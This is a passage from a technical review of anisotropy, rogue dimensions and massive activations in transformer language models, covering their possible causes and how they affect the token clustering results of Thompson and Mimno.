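| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The clearest result, which the copying problem does not affect, comes from BERT's layer 11. After one coordinate is deleted there, the new cosine similarities explain less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explain 23% after three coordinates, or perhaps five, are deleted.

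In BERT's last layer, cosine similarity depends heavily on one coordinate, but Euclidean distance hardly depends on any single coordinate. The likely reason is that the top coordinate has a large mean c and only a moderate variance. If its values for two tokens are c + d and c + d′, its term in the dot product is

(c + d)(c + d′) = c² + c(d + d′) + dd′

In the dot product of two tokens' vectors, the coordinate's large mean c multiplies each token's small deviation, d or d′. In the distance between the two tokens, c cancels and only d − d′ remains. Ordinary k-means, which uses distance, should therefore give similar clusters with or without this coordinate, but spherical k-means, which uses cosine similarity, may not.

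The distance figures for GPT-2 probably reflect first tokens more than ordinary ones. In layer 8, r² is 0.990 after deleting one coordinate and 0.007 after deleting three. A few extreme pairs can cause such a drop because they weigh heavily in a correlation, even though only about 1.6% of the pairs include a first token. If first tokens have huge values in three coordinates, they remain far from all other tokens after one deletion but not after three. An r² of 0.007 therefore does not mean that three coordinates determine the distances between ordinary tokens.

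### Position 0 and the full stop

Timkey and van Schijndel also plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. In many layers the values form two separate groups, one made up of tokens at position 0 or of full stops. The same coordinate often shows this pattern in several successive layers, because each block adds its output to its input. Where such a coordinate dominates the cosine similarity, a high similarity between two tokens may mean only that they are in the same group.

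These coordinates affect the models' predictions less than they affect cosine similarity, at least near the output. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

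*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. Disabling coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

Kovaleva and colleagues, by contrast, disabled the coordinates in all 12 layers. Disabling them only in the last layer did not disrupt BERT, and disabling them in the last two layers gave a loss of 2.67. So the two studies agree about the end of the network. The coordinates matter in earlier layers because later blocks use them, but they have little remaining use by the last layer.

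Setting a coordinate to zero also removes its mean, so a large effect does not show that the coordinate carries information about individual tokens. BERT can also largely adapt to losing these coordinates through further training. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both before training BERT further on a specific task, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points across nine language-understanding tests.

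### Position, normalisation or frequency?

Three studies trace the rogue dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa to different sources. All three find coordinates 77 and 588 in RoBERTa. In BERT, one study finds coordinate 557 and the other two find 308 and 381, probably because they used different versions of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that copies of BERT-base from two repositories had outliers at different coordinates, so a coordinate's number has no meaning of its own.

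*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) attributes the outliers to positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position. Coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's token vectors. It also stands out in BERT's embedding for the first position, but not in the embeddings for other positions or for word pieces. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the largest value in almost all positional embeddings from the fourth on.

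Luo and colleagues then trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with positional embeddings and one without. Only the model with positional embeddings developed an outlier, at coordinate 81. But the other model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first. It may have lacked an outlier because it had learned so little.

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position, and the outlier coordinates contributed most to its output. The result is weaker evidence that these coordinates encode position than it first appears. The classifier had no constant term, and the researchers measured each coordinate's contribution as its value times its weight. A large constant coordinate could therefore have served as that term and scored highly without carrying any information about position.

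Kovaleva and colleagues point instead to the learned scale γ and bias β of layer normalisation, the last step of every BERT and RoBERTa block. At coordinates 308 and 381, both parameters are at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of BERT's layers. A large β produces a constant coordinate by adding the same amount to every token, while a large γ produces a varying one by magnifying the differences between tokens.

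They also tested whether the outliers come from the input. When they set the outlier coordinates to zero in BERT's word-piece, segment and positional embeddings and in the normalisation that follows, the outliers still appeared in later layers. This counts against Luo and colleagues' view that the outliers simply pass from the positional embeddings to later layers. Positional embeddings might still matter during training, even if the trained model can produce the outliers without them.

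The third explanation is word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in layers 4 to 6 for coordinate 381. When they disabled both coordinates, BERT predicted frequent words too often and rare words too seldom.

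To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. They then disabled each model's outliers one at a time and measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training text | Full model | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
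| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model supports the frequency account, since removing its outliers does little damage. But its training text was partly nonsense, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that its lower quality may explain some of the difference. The second model fits poorly with their view that the separator's high frequency contributes to the effect. Making separators rarer increased the damage from removing the worst outlier, though that model also had only one outlier whose removal was damaging. The experiment measures how much a model depends on a coordinate rather than how large the coordinate is, and the third model still developed two outliers.

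Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT and RoBERTa, because every input has the same marker at position 0, and that marker is also one of the most frequent tokens. Frequency cannot explain why GPT-2's vectors at position 0 are almost identical in direction, because GPT-2 has no such marker by default and any word can come first. Position 0 is not the full explanation either, because full stops later in a text also have unusual values.

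The three accounts are therefore partly compatible. The normalisation account explains how BERT and RoBERTa produce the large values, while the position and frequency accounts explain which tokens get them. GPT-2 needs a different account of how the values arise, because its blocks do not end with normalisation.

First tokens and full stops may be alike in receiving a lot of attention. Puccetti and colleagues found that tokens with large outlier values tend to receive attention from most other tokens. In an example from BERT's tenth layer, this pattern disappeared when they disabled the outliers. Tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks, and they have been central to research on newer models.

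### Massive activations in newer models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied extreme values that occur at only a few tokens. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short text has at most four massive activations in this model, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token.

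Coordinates with massive activations differ from those that are extreme for most tokens, such as the ones in BERT that Kovaleva and colleagues found to be abnormally large for up to 95% of tokens. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, none of the coordinates with massive activations were among those that are large across many tokens.

Massive activations can concentrate a layer's variance in one coordinate while barely raising the mean cosine. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 at the first token of each 128-token input and zero everywhere else. Its variance is about 70,000, which could easily exceed that of all the other coordinates combined. But only one random pair in 16,384 consists of two first tokens, so the coordinate adds almost nothing to the mean cosine.

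Massive activations could explain why Holmström and colleagues needed at most two directions to cover 98% of the variance in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found such activations in that model from layer 7 until nearly the last layer. They would explain the model's mean cosine of 0.99 only if most of the sampled vectors include a first token, for example because each vector is an average over a sentence.

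Sun, Canziani and colleagues also worked out how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so self-attention applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward network responds to this direction. Its output in a few coordinates grows with the square of how far the vector extends along it.
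3. The block adds these huge values to the running sum, where they persist through the middle layers.
4. One or more late blocks add values of opposite sign, which cancel them.

In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations at position 0. After step 2, the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B had cosine similarities close to 1 with each other, much like first tokens in GPT-2. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger to a single coordinate in the input to the feed-forward network. This coordinate controls whether a token develops massive activations, and its position is fixed for each model.

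Massive activations seem to act as constants, in that the model needs their values but not their variation from text to text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero in the layer of LLaMA2-13B where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When the researchers instead set the activations to their average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88.

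The model probably needs these coordinates for attention. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant, and an attention sink can take up the surplus. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, removed the sink in Llama-3-8B by clamping three coordinates with massive activations. Li found that GPT-2 and Pythia-410m produce sinks by other means, so results from Llama do not necessarily apply to GPT-2.

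Models can also have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one with a second normalisation at the end of each block. The largest activation in that model was 520, compared with 3,818 without the extra normalisation, while the share of sinks was about the same (44.7% compared with 46.0%) and perplexity was slightly better. Sun, Chen and colleagues eliminated massive activations in a small GPT-2 by giving each attention head a learned constant to attend to.

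Some changes to the architecture do not prevent these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for the information used in predictions. These models developed the same kind of outlier at the first token inside that channel.

Coordinates that are large at all positions may have a separate cause. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) let the attention weights in a GPT-2 model add up to less than 1. The first token then received the most attention in 2% of cases instead of 53%, but large coordinates remained. These large coordinates depended on the training algorithm. Their kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme, was 140 with Adam, the usual algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each parameter separately. With plain gradient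 descent, it was about 3.

However, low kurtosis does not guarantee a low mean cosine. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but it can spread one large coordinate evenly over hundreds. So a model without rogue dimensions could still have a long shared vector.

The tokens researchers sample can also affect whether a newer model appears to have outliers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions cover 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, it reports values of at most 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions are needed to cover a similar share. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that almost every word piece produces massive activations in Llama-3-8B when it comes first in the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* may have missed these because Llama's inputs usually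 begin with a special start marker. If the marker takes the first position, a sample of only ordinary words will not include the massive activations there.

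## Why do trained transformers develop a shared direction?

The best experimental evidence suggests that the shared direction comes from rare words combined with the training algorithm Adam. However, this evidence covers only the embedding matrix, the table of learned vectors for the vocabulary. Other explanations are based on self-attention or on how the vectors vary locally, and none of them predicts the layer profiles of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

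### Rare words and Adam

To predict a word piece, a model compares its final vector h with an output vector eᵢ for each word piece i in the vocabulary. The score of i is eᵢ · h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

Training then adjusts the output vectors to make the correct word piece t more probable. With plain gradient descent and step size η, the changes are

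Δeₜ = η(1 − pₜ)h, and Δeᵢ = −ηpᵢh for every other i

Each training update moves the correct word piece's vector towards the final vector h and moves all the others away from it. A rare word piece is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates push it away from the final vectors.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, traced anisotropy to rare and unused tokens and described the resulting embeddings as a narrow cone. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, disagreed that the embeddings form a cone. They argued that the embeddings drift together in common directions, which leaves the cloud off-centre rather than long and thin, and that a simple transformation restores isotropy.

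*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) identifies a gap in this explanation. The predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the update to the correct token's output vector exactly cancels the combined updates to all the others, and plain gradient descent cannot move the average output vector.

Suppose a vocabulary has ten words, with one making up 91% of the text and the other nine 1% each. Suppose also that the final vector is always h and that the untrained model gives each word a probability of 0.1. Leaving out η, the average update is 0.81h for the frequent word and −0.09h for each rare word, so the ten updates add up to zero.

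Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer gets steps about ten times larger relative to its gradient. In the example, dividing by √0.91 and √0.01 gives 0.85h for the frequent word and −0.9h for each rare one. The updates now add up to −7.25h, so the average output vector moves away from h.

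To test this, they trained models with Coupled Adam, a variant of Adam that uses the same divisor for every word's embedding. The table shows the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 125 million | 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 |
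| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 |

If the embeddings have similar lengths, the square of this ratio is their mean cosine, so a ratio of 0.82 corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.67, and a ratio of 0.03 to almost zero. Plain gradient descent with momentum, applied only to the embeddings, also kept the ratio at 0.02 or below in the 125-million-parameter models. The shift is not needed for good predictions. After training on 20 billion tokens, the smallest model had a slightly lower test loss with Coupled Adam (2.97) than with Adam (3.03), although the 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 billion tokens, did slightly worse with Coupled Adam.

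This is strong causal evidence, because each pair of models differed only in how the algorithm updated the embeddings. But the ten-word example works only because the final vector is always h. If the final vectors pointed equally in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel out over many tokens. So this explains how embeddings drift away from a direction that the final vectors already share, but not why they share it.

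### From the output matrix to layer 0

GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa use the same matrix for input embeddings and output vectors (weight tying), so any drift in the output vectors also appears in layer 0.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the output side has more influence than the input side on the matrix they share. They compared a version of OLMo-1B that has a tied matrix with one that has separate input and output matrices. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the tied matrix was also more similar to the output matrix in a second pair of models.

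A tied embedding matrix resembles an output matrix because the output side produces much larger gradients early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues rescaled the input-side gradients, the tied matrix became less like an output matrix. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also attributes the common shift to the output embeddings rather than the input embeddings.

### Does the last layer's shared vector encode word frequency?

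A model needs some way to make common words more probable than rare ones in every context. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) reports that BERT and GPT-2 do this partly with the bias β of the last layer normalisation before the output matrix. The bias adds β · eᵢ to the score of word piece i, whatever the text. In the smallest GPT-2, β · eᵢ has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency.

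Removing β made the models' predictions, averaged over 5,000 sequences of web text, match the word frequencies of the training corpus less closely. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ, rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base, and rare words became more probable. In the two largest GPT-2 models it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so these models must represent word frequency mostly in other ways.

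The bias direction also contributes to the anisotropy of the embedding matrix. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed this direction from BERT-base's word embeddings, the embeddings' mean cosine similarity fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

None of this shows that the last layer's shared vector encodes the corpus word distribution. In BERT, the bias β belongs to a prediction head that comes after block 12 and has its own normalisation, so the layer-12 vectors do not contain it. Just before the head adds β, its vectors are almost at right angles to β, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the frequency bias is absent from the hidden states before the prediction head, though the vectors could still carry frequency information in other directions.

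In GPT-2, β is part of the final normalisation, so the layer-12 vectors from the Hugging Face library and their shared vector include it. β is probably only a small part of that shared vector, since Adler and colleagues found high similarity between word types before this normalisation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the coordinates responsible for most of the mean cosine to zero near the output barely changed GPT-2's predictions. If those coordinates carried the corpus word distribution, the predictions should have changed noticeably.

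Even if the shared vector perfectly encoded the corpus word distribution, it would not make each cluster repeat that distribution, because clusters depend on the differences between tokens and the shared vector is the same for every token.

### Self-attention

Rare words do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy, because models without a large vocabulary are also anisotropic. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that build their representations from characters or bytes. All of them had a high mean cosine similarity in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the rest.

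The researchers also found anisotropy in models trained on speech and images. Three speech models had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers were anisotropic, but MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low similarity throughout. Most image models built on convolutions, an older design without self-attention, were isotropic.

These results show that anisotropy does not require a long tail of rare words, but they do not rule out a role for uneven frequencies. English text hardly uses most of the 256 possible byte values, and Whisper, one of the speech models, outputs text in word pieces. The image models are better evidence on whether uneven frequencies are necessary.

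Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention to focus. An attention head computes a query vector q for each token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to, and a softmax over the products q · k gives the attention weights. In BERT models saved at many points during training, the average query and the average key in almost every head came to point in similar or opposite directions, while attention became concentrated on fewer tokens. In their account, the alignment makes the products larger, which allows sharper attention.

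This mechanism does not work as described. Write each query as q̄ + q′ and each key as k̄ + k′, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. Then

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The average key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, however well it aligns with the average query. A large average query can sharpen attention through q̄ · k′, which raises the scores of the same keys for every query. That might help produce attention sinks, but it does not require the keys to share a direction.

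Godey and colleagues also added a constant vector to the inputs of an untrained block with BERT's initial settings. The outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs at every length of the added vector. This is expected because self-attention averages information from many tokens, which shrinks the parts that differ between tokens but not the shared vector. An untrained block can thus slightly strengthen an existing shared direction. Attention sharpened only slightly when the added vector was short, so the experiment does not show how a large shared vector first develops. The researchers say their work identifies correlated factors rather than causes.

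They also conclude that anisotropy is not always tied to a drift of the representations, partly because, across GPT-2's layers, the mean cosine had no significant rank correlation with the length of the shared vector. This test is misleading, because the mean cosine depends on the shared vector's length relative to the token vectors, and GPT-2's vectors grow with depth. If every vector is scaled to length 1, a high mean cosine always implies a long shared vector.

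### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, even though they predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop during training as earlier theories predicted.

Machina and Mercer single out the large Pythia models as isotropic. These models use self-attention, so self-attention alone cannot be enough to make every layer anisotropic. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that Pythia is more isotropic because its input and output matrices are separate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because all eight sizes of Pythia have separate matrices, not just the large ones. Machina and Mercer's analysis suggests that the isotropy comes from the final layer normalisation, which training optimises for isotropy in these models. Vectors that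 are isotropic after that step could still have had a strong shared direction in the middle layers, so the Pythia result is strongest as evidence against claims about the last layer.

### A geometric account

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* attributes anisotropy to the way training treats small and large variations in the vectors. It assumes that the vectors around any given word lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The argument has three steps:

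1. The embeddings of frequent words vary little, so training sees only a small patch of the surface around them.
2. A small patch is almost flat. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the tangent takes you only about 0.005 away from the circle.
3. A layer's weight updates are proportional to its inputs, so the flat directions get much larger updates than the curved ones. Later updates, attention and the additions in each block then reinforce them.

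The evidence for the first step is mixed. Across saved versions of each model, the study measured how far each word's embedding strayed from its average position. In six Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of word frequency. In EuroBERT, which learns by filling in masked tokens, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter model and 0.1 for the 610-million-parameter one. The negative correlations might also come from the Adam optimizer, which takes relatively larger steps for rare words.

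For the later steps, the study used ten models, including EuroBERT, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo-1B but not BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. It took the main directions of variation in each layer early in training and compared the gradients along them with those along an equal number of perpendicular directions. At the input of EuroBERT-610m's last layer, the squared gradient was 20.6 times as large along the main directions as along the perpendicular ones early in training, but only 1.6 times late in training.

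A ratio above 1 is weak evidence for the theory. The gradient of a layer's weights multiplies each input by an error signal, so the directions in which the inputs vary most would get the largest gradients even if the error signal were random. The analysis also subtracts the average vector first, so it could help explain why variance concentrates in a few directions, but not why the shared vector is long.

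### Which differences do these explanations predict?

Rare words, Adam and weight tying together should produce a shared direction at layer 0, but they don't explain why the mean cosine there is so much higher in GPT-2 than in RoBERTa or BERT. The gap may exist because BERT's prediction head has a separate bias for every word piece, which GPT-2 lacks. This bias could make rare words improbable without moving their embeddings. But removing it raised BERT-base's KL divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, so BERT does not seem to rely on it much.

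In later layers, embedding drift explains even less. BERT's mean cosine is far higher at layer 11 than at layer 0, so most of the shared direction must arise in the blocks. The output matrix does affect the blocks during training, because gradient descent moves the final vector h in the direction

eₜ − Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

If every output vector contains the same component, that component appears once in eₜ and once in the weighted average, and the two cancel. A shift common to all output vectors therefore does not push the final vectors in that direction.

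Self-attention also explains the profiles poorly. If each block strengthened the shared direction slightly, the mean cosine would rise steadily with depth, but in GPT-2 it falls from layer 1 to layer 8. The steep rise at the end of GPT-2 cannot help attention in a later block, because layer 12 is the last. A shared direction could persist there because it does little harm. If all output vectors have nearly the same value in some coordinate, a huge value of h in that coordinate adds the same amount to every score and leaves the predictions unchanged. This would explain why the large coordinates survive training, but not how they arise.

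BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture, so the contrast between them must come from how their developers trained them, including the text and vocabulary they used. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the embeddings of their small models shifted further with more training text, which fits RoBERTa's higher value at layer 0. However, more text also meant more training steps in those experiments.

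Training choices that change the output matrix may have little effect on the last layer's vectors. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with different settings. Batch size and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, strongly affected how evenly the output matrix used its dimensions but barely changed the last layer's vectors. How evenly those vectors used their dimensions showed little correlation with how evenly the output matrix did.

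The geometric account predicts weaker effects in models trained on masked tokens, because frequent words' embeddings were less tightly confined in EuroBERT. BERT fits this prediction, but RoBERTa does not, since its mean cosine is higher than GPT-2's in most layers. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) found that anisotropy peaked in the middle layers of models that predict the next token and was spread more evenly across the layers of encoders such as BERT. GPT-2 also predicts the next token, but its mean cosine has nearly the opposite profile, rather than a peak in the middle layers.

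Comparing the models trained with Adam and Coupled Adam would directly test whether embedding drift also causes the shared direction in later layers. If it does, the mean cosine in those layers should also be much lower with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured only the embedding matrix.

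## What happened when tokens from different layers were clustered?

In 2020, Thompson and Mimno clustered tokens from the last three layers of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. All three BERT layers gave good clusters. GPT-2 gave poor clusters in its last layer and much better ones in layers 10 and 11. RoBERTa gave poor clusters in all three layers. They had predicted that GPT-2's last layer would cluster poorly because of its anisotropy, but the RoBERTa result surprised them, and they found no clear cause for it.

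### The experiment

The texts came from three English collections.

| Collection | Documents | Word types | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 1,000 | 22,000 | 1.2 million |
| US Supreme Court opinions, 1980 to 2019 | 5,300 | 58,000 | 10.8 million |
| Amazon product reviews | 100,000 | 52,000 | 9.4 million |

Thompson and Mimno chose Wikipedia as the easiest case, because its articles resemble the models' training text. The resemblance is weaker for GPT-2, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from its training data. The court opinions are long and full of legal terms. The reviews are short and varied, with 25,000 each for books, electronics, music, and films and television.

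The procedure had four steps:

1. Cut each document into blocks of the maximum length the model accepts, and run the model on them.
2. Average the vectors of each word's pieces.
3. Remove words that occur in more than 25% of the documents or in fewer than five documents.
4. Sort the remaining vectors with spherical k-means into 50, 100 or 500 clusters, ten times for each setting.

Step 3 removes words after the model has read the text, so the removed words still influence the vectors of their neighbours. This step should remove full stops and most grammatical words, and the long blocks of Wikipedia text contain few first tokens, so the extreme vectors at position 0 and at full stops probably had little effect on the Wikipedia clusters.

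For comparison, they trained topic models with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most widely used topic modeling method. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. It ignores word order and learns only from which words occur in the same documents.

### Four measures

Word entropy measures how varied the words in a cluster z are:

H(z) = −Σᵢ Pr(wᵢ|z) log Pr(wᵢ|z)

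Here Pr(wᵢ|z) is the share of the cluster's tokens that belong to word type wᵢ. The entropy is 0 if the cluster contains a single word type and highest, at about 10 for the Wikipedia collection, if all word types are equally common in it. Neither extreme is good, because the cluster is then too narrow or too general.

Exclusivity measures how far a word belongs to one cluster rather than to the others:

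exclusivity(w, z) = Pr(w|z) / Σ_z′ Pr(w|z′)

A cluster's score is the average over its 20 most common words. Suppose two clusters are the same size, one about music and one about war.

| Word | Music cluster | War cluster | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| album | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| army | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| troops | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| year | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each cluster has an entropy of 0.94. In the music cluster, "guitar" and "album" each have an exclusivity of 1 and "year" has 0.5, so the average is 0.83.

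The other two measures test whether a cluster's top 20 words tend to occur together. Internal coherence counts documents in the collection itself:

Σᵢ Σⱼ<ᵢ log [(D(wᵢ, wⱼ) + ε) / D(wᵢ)]

D(wᵢ) is the number of documents that contain wᵢ, and D(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the number that contain both wᵢ and wⱼ. If "guitar" occurs in 40 documents and "album" occurs in 20 of these, the pair adds log(20/40), or −0.69.

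External coherence uses a separate collection of *New York Times* articles and counts how often words fall within the same 25-word window:

Σᵢ Σⱼ<ᵢ log [(Pr(wᵢ, wⱼ) + ε) / (Pr(wᵢ) Pr(wⱼ))]

If two words each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.1%, the pair adds log 10, or about 2.3. Unrelated words with the same frequencies would occur together in 0.01% of windows and add 0.

The constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Thompson and Mimno set it to 10⁻¹², which increases the penalty for words that never occur together, although they write that it reduces it. If "guitar" and "album" never shared a document, the pair would add −3.7 to internal coherence with ε = 1, but −31.3 with ε = 10⁻¹². A single pair at −31.3 lowers the total more than 45 pairs at −0.69 each, so the average internal coherence may depend mainly on how many pairs never occur together.

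### What complete collapse would look like

If Pr(w|z) matched the corpus word distribution in all K clusters, every word would have an exclusivity of 1/K, which is 0.02 for 50 clusters and 0.002 for 500. In the example above, both clusters would have the word shares in the last column, with an exclusivity of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.57.

Topic uniqueness, a related score based on how many clusters have a word among their top words, also has a minimum of 1/K. Wu, Nguyen and Luu (2024), in *A Survey on Neural Topic Models*, object to measures of this kind because some words belong in several topics, as "chip" does in food and electronics. The objection also applies to exclusivity. If a model splits the two senses of "metal" into two clusters with equal shares, the word's exclusivity is at most 0.5 in each, even though the split is what a researcher wants. But such splits could not bring the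 average anywhere near 0.002.

Complete collapse would give every cluster the same top words, the most common ones that survive the filter. Such clusters can still have respectable internal coherence, but their external coherence should be poor. Two unrelated words that each occur in 240 of 1,000 documents share about 58 documents by chance, so the pair adds about −1.4 to internal coherence and avoids the much larger penalty for pairs that never share a document. The same pair would add about 0 to external coherence.

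### Results by model and layer

Thompson and Mimno report the comparison of layers for Wikipedia.

| Model | Layers | Coherence | Exclusivity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 to 12 | External: level with LDA at 50 and 100 clusters, higher at 500 | At least as high as LDA | Fairly low |
| GPT-2 | 10 and 11 | External: higher than LDA at 500 clusters | Better than in layer 12 | Better than in layer 12 |
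| GPT-2 | 12 | Internal fairly good, external poor | Low | Low |
| RoBERTa | 10 to 12 | Fairly good | Very low | High |

The three BERT layers hardly differed, though the last layer did slightly better when there were many clusters. BERT's internal coherence was similar to LDA's at 50 and 100 clusters but lower at 500. Thompson and Mimno suggest that LDA was fitting noise in the collection with 500 topics.

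Clustering tokens from the last layer of GPT-2 produced clusters that resembled each other and often reproduced the overall word distribution of the Wikipedia collection. They had fairly good internal coherence but poor external coherence, as expected from collapse. The second-to-last layer produced much better clusters.

Layer 10 of GPT-2 had good external coherence but by far the worst internal coherence of any setting at 500 clusters. Thompson and Mimno think this layer may rely more on what GPT-2 learned in training than on the collection. A simpler explanation is that a cluster of related but fairly rare words may well contain many pairs that never appear together in any of the 1,000 articles, and because ε is small, each of these pairs lowers the score by about 30.

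RoBERTa failed differently. Some of its clusters contained only one to three word types, such as "game", "games" and "Game", or "ago" alone. The remaining tokens fell into a smaller number of general clusters that were closer to the corpus distribution. With 500 clusters, 25 to 50 had fewer than ten top words that also occurred in the *New York Times* articles, compared with about 10 for BERT and 7 for layer 11 of GPT-2. The coherence averages exclude these clusters, which may be one reason RoBERTa's coherence looks better than its clusters are.

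RoBERTa produced a mixture of general clusters and very narrow ones, so its clusters did not collapse completely. One cluster contained only "ago", which makes it about as different from the full corpus as a cluster can be.

### "Land" and "metal"

To find words with several meanings, Thompson and Mimno searched automatically for words that ranked high in clusters with very different word distributions. The table shows some of the words that appeared alongside "land" and "metal" when there were 500 clusters.

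| Word | LDA | BERT, layer 12 | GPT-2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| land (first cluster) | sea, coast, beach | arrived, landing, departed | arrived, landed, ashore |
| land (second cluster) | acres, property, settlers | property, estate, farm | sea, ice, forest |
| metal (first cluster) | potassium, sodium, lithium | elements, electron, atomic | plutonium, hydrogen, carbon |
| metal (second cluster) | folk, bands, genre | rock, jazz, punk | rock, punk, disco |

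All three methods separate the material sense from the music sense. Only BERT and GPT-2 separate the verb "land" from the noun, which LDA can hardly do because it ignores word order. The search favours words whose clusters differ greatly, so these examples are the best cases rather than typical ones.

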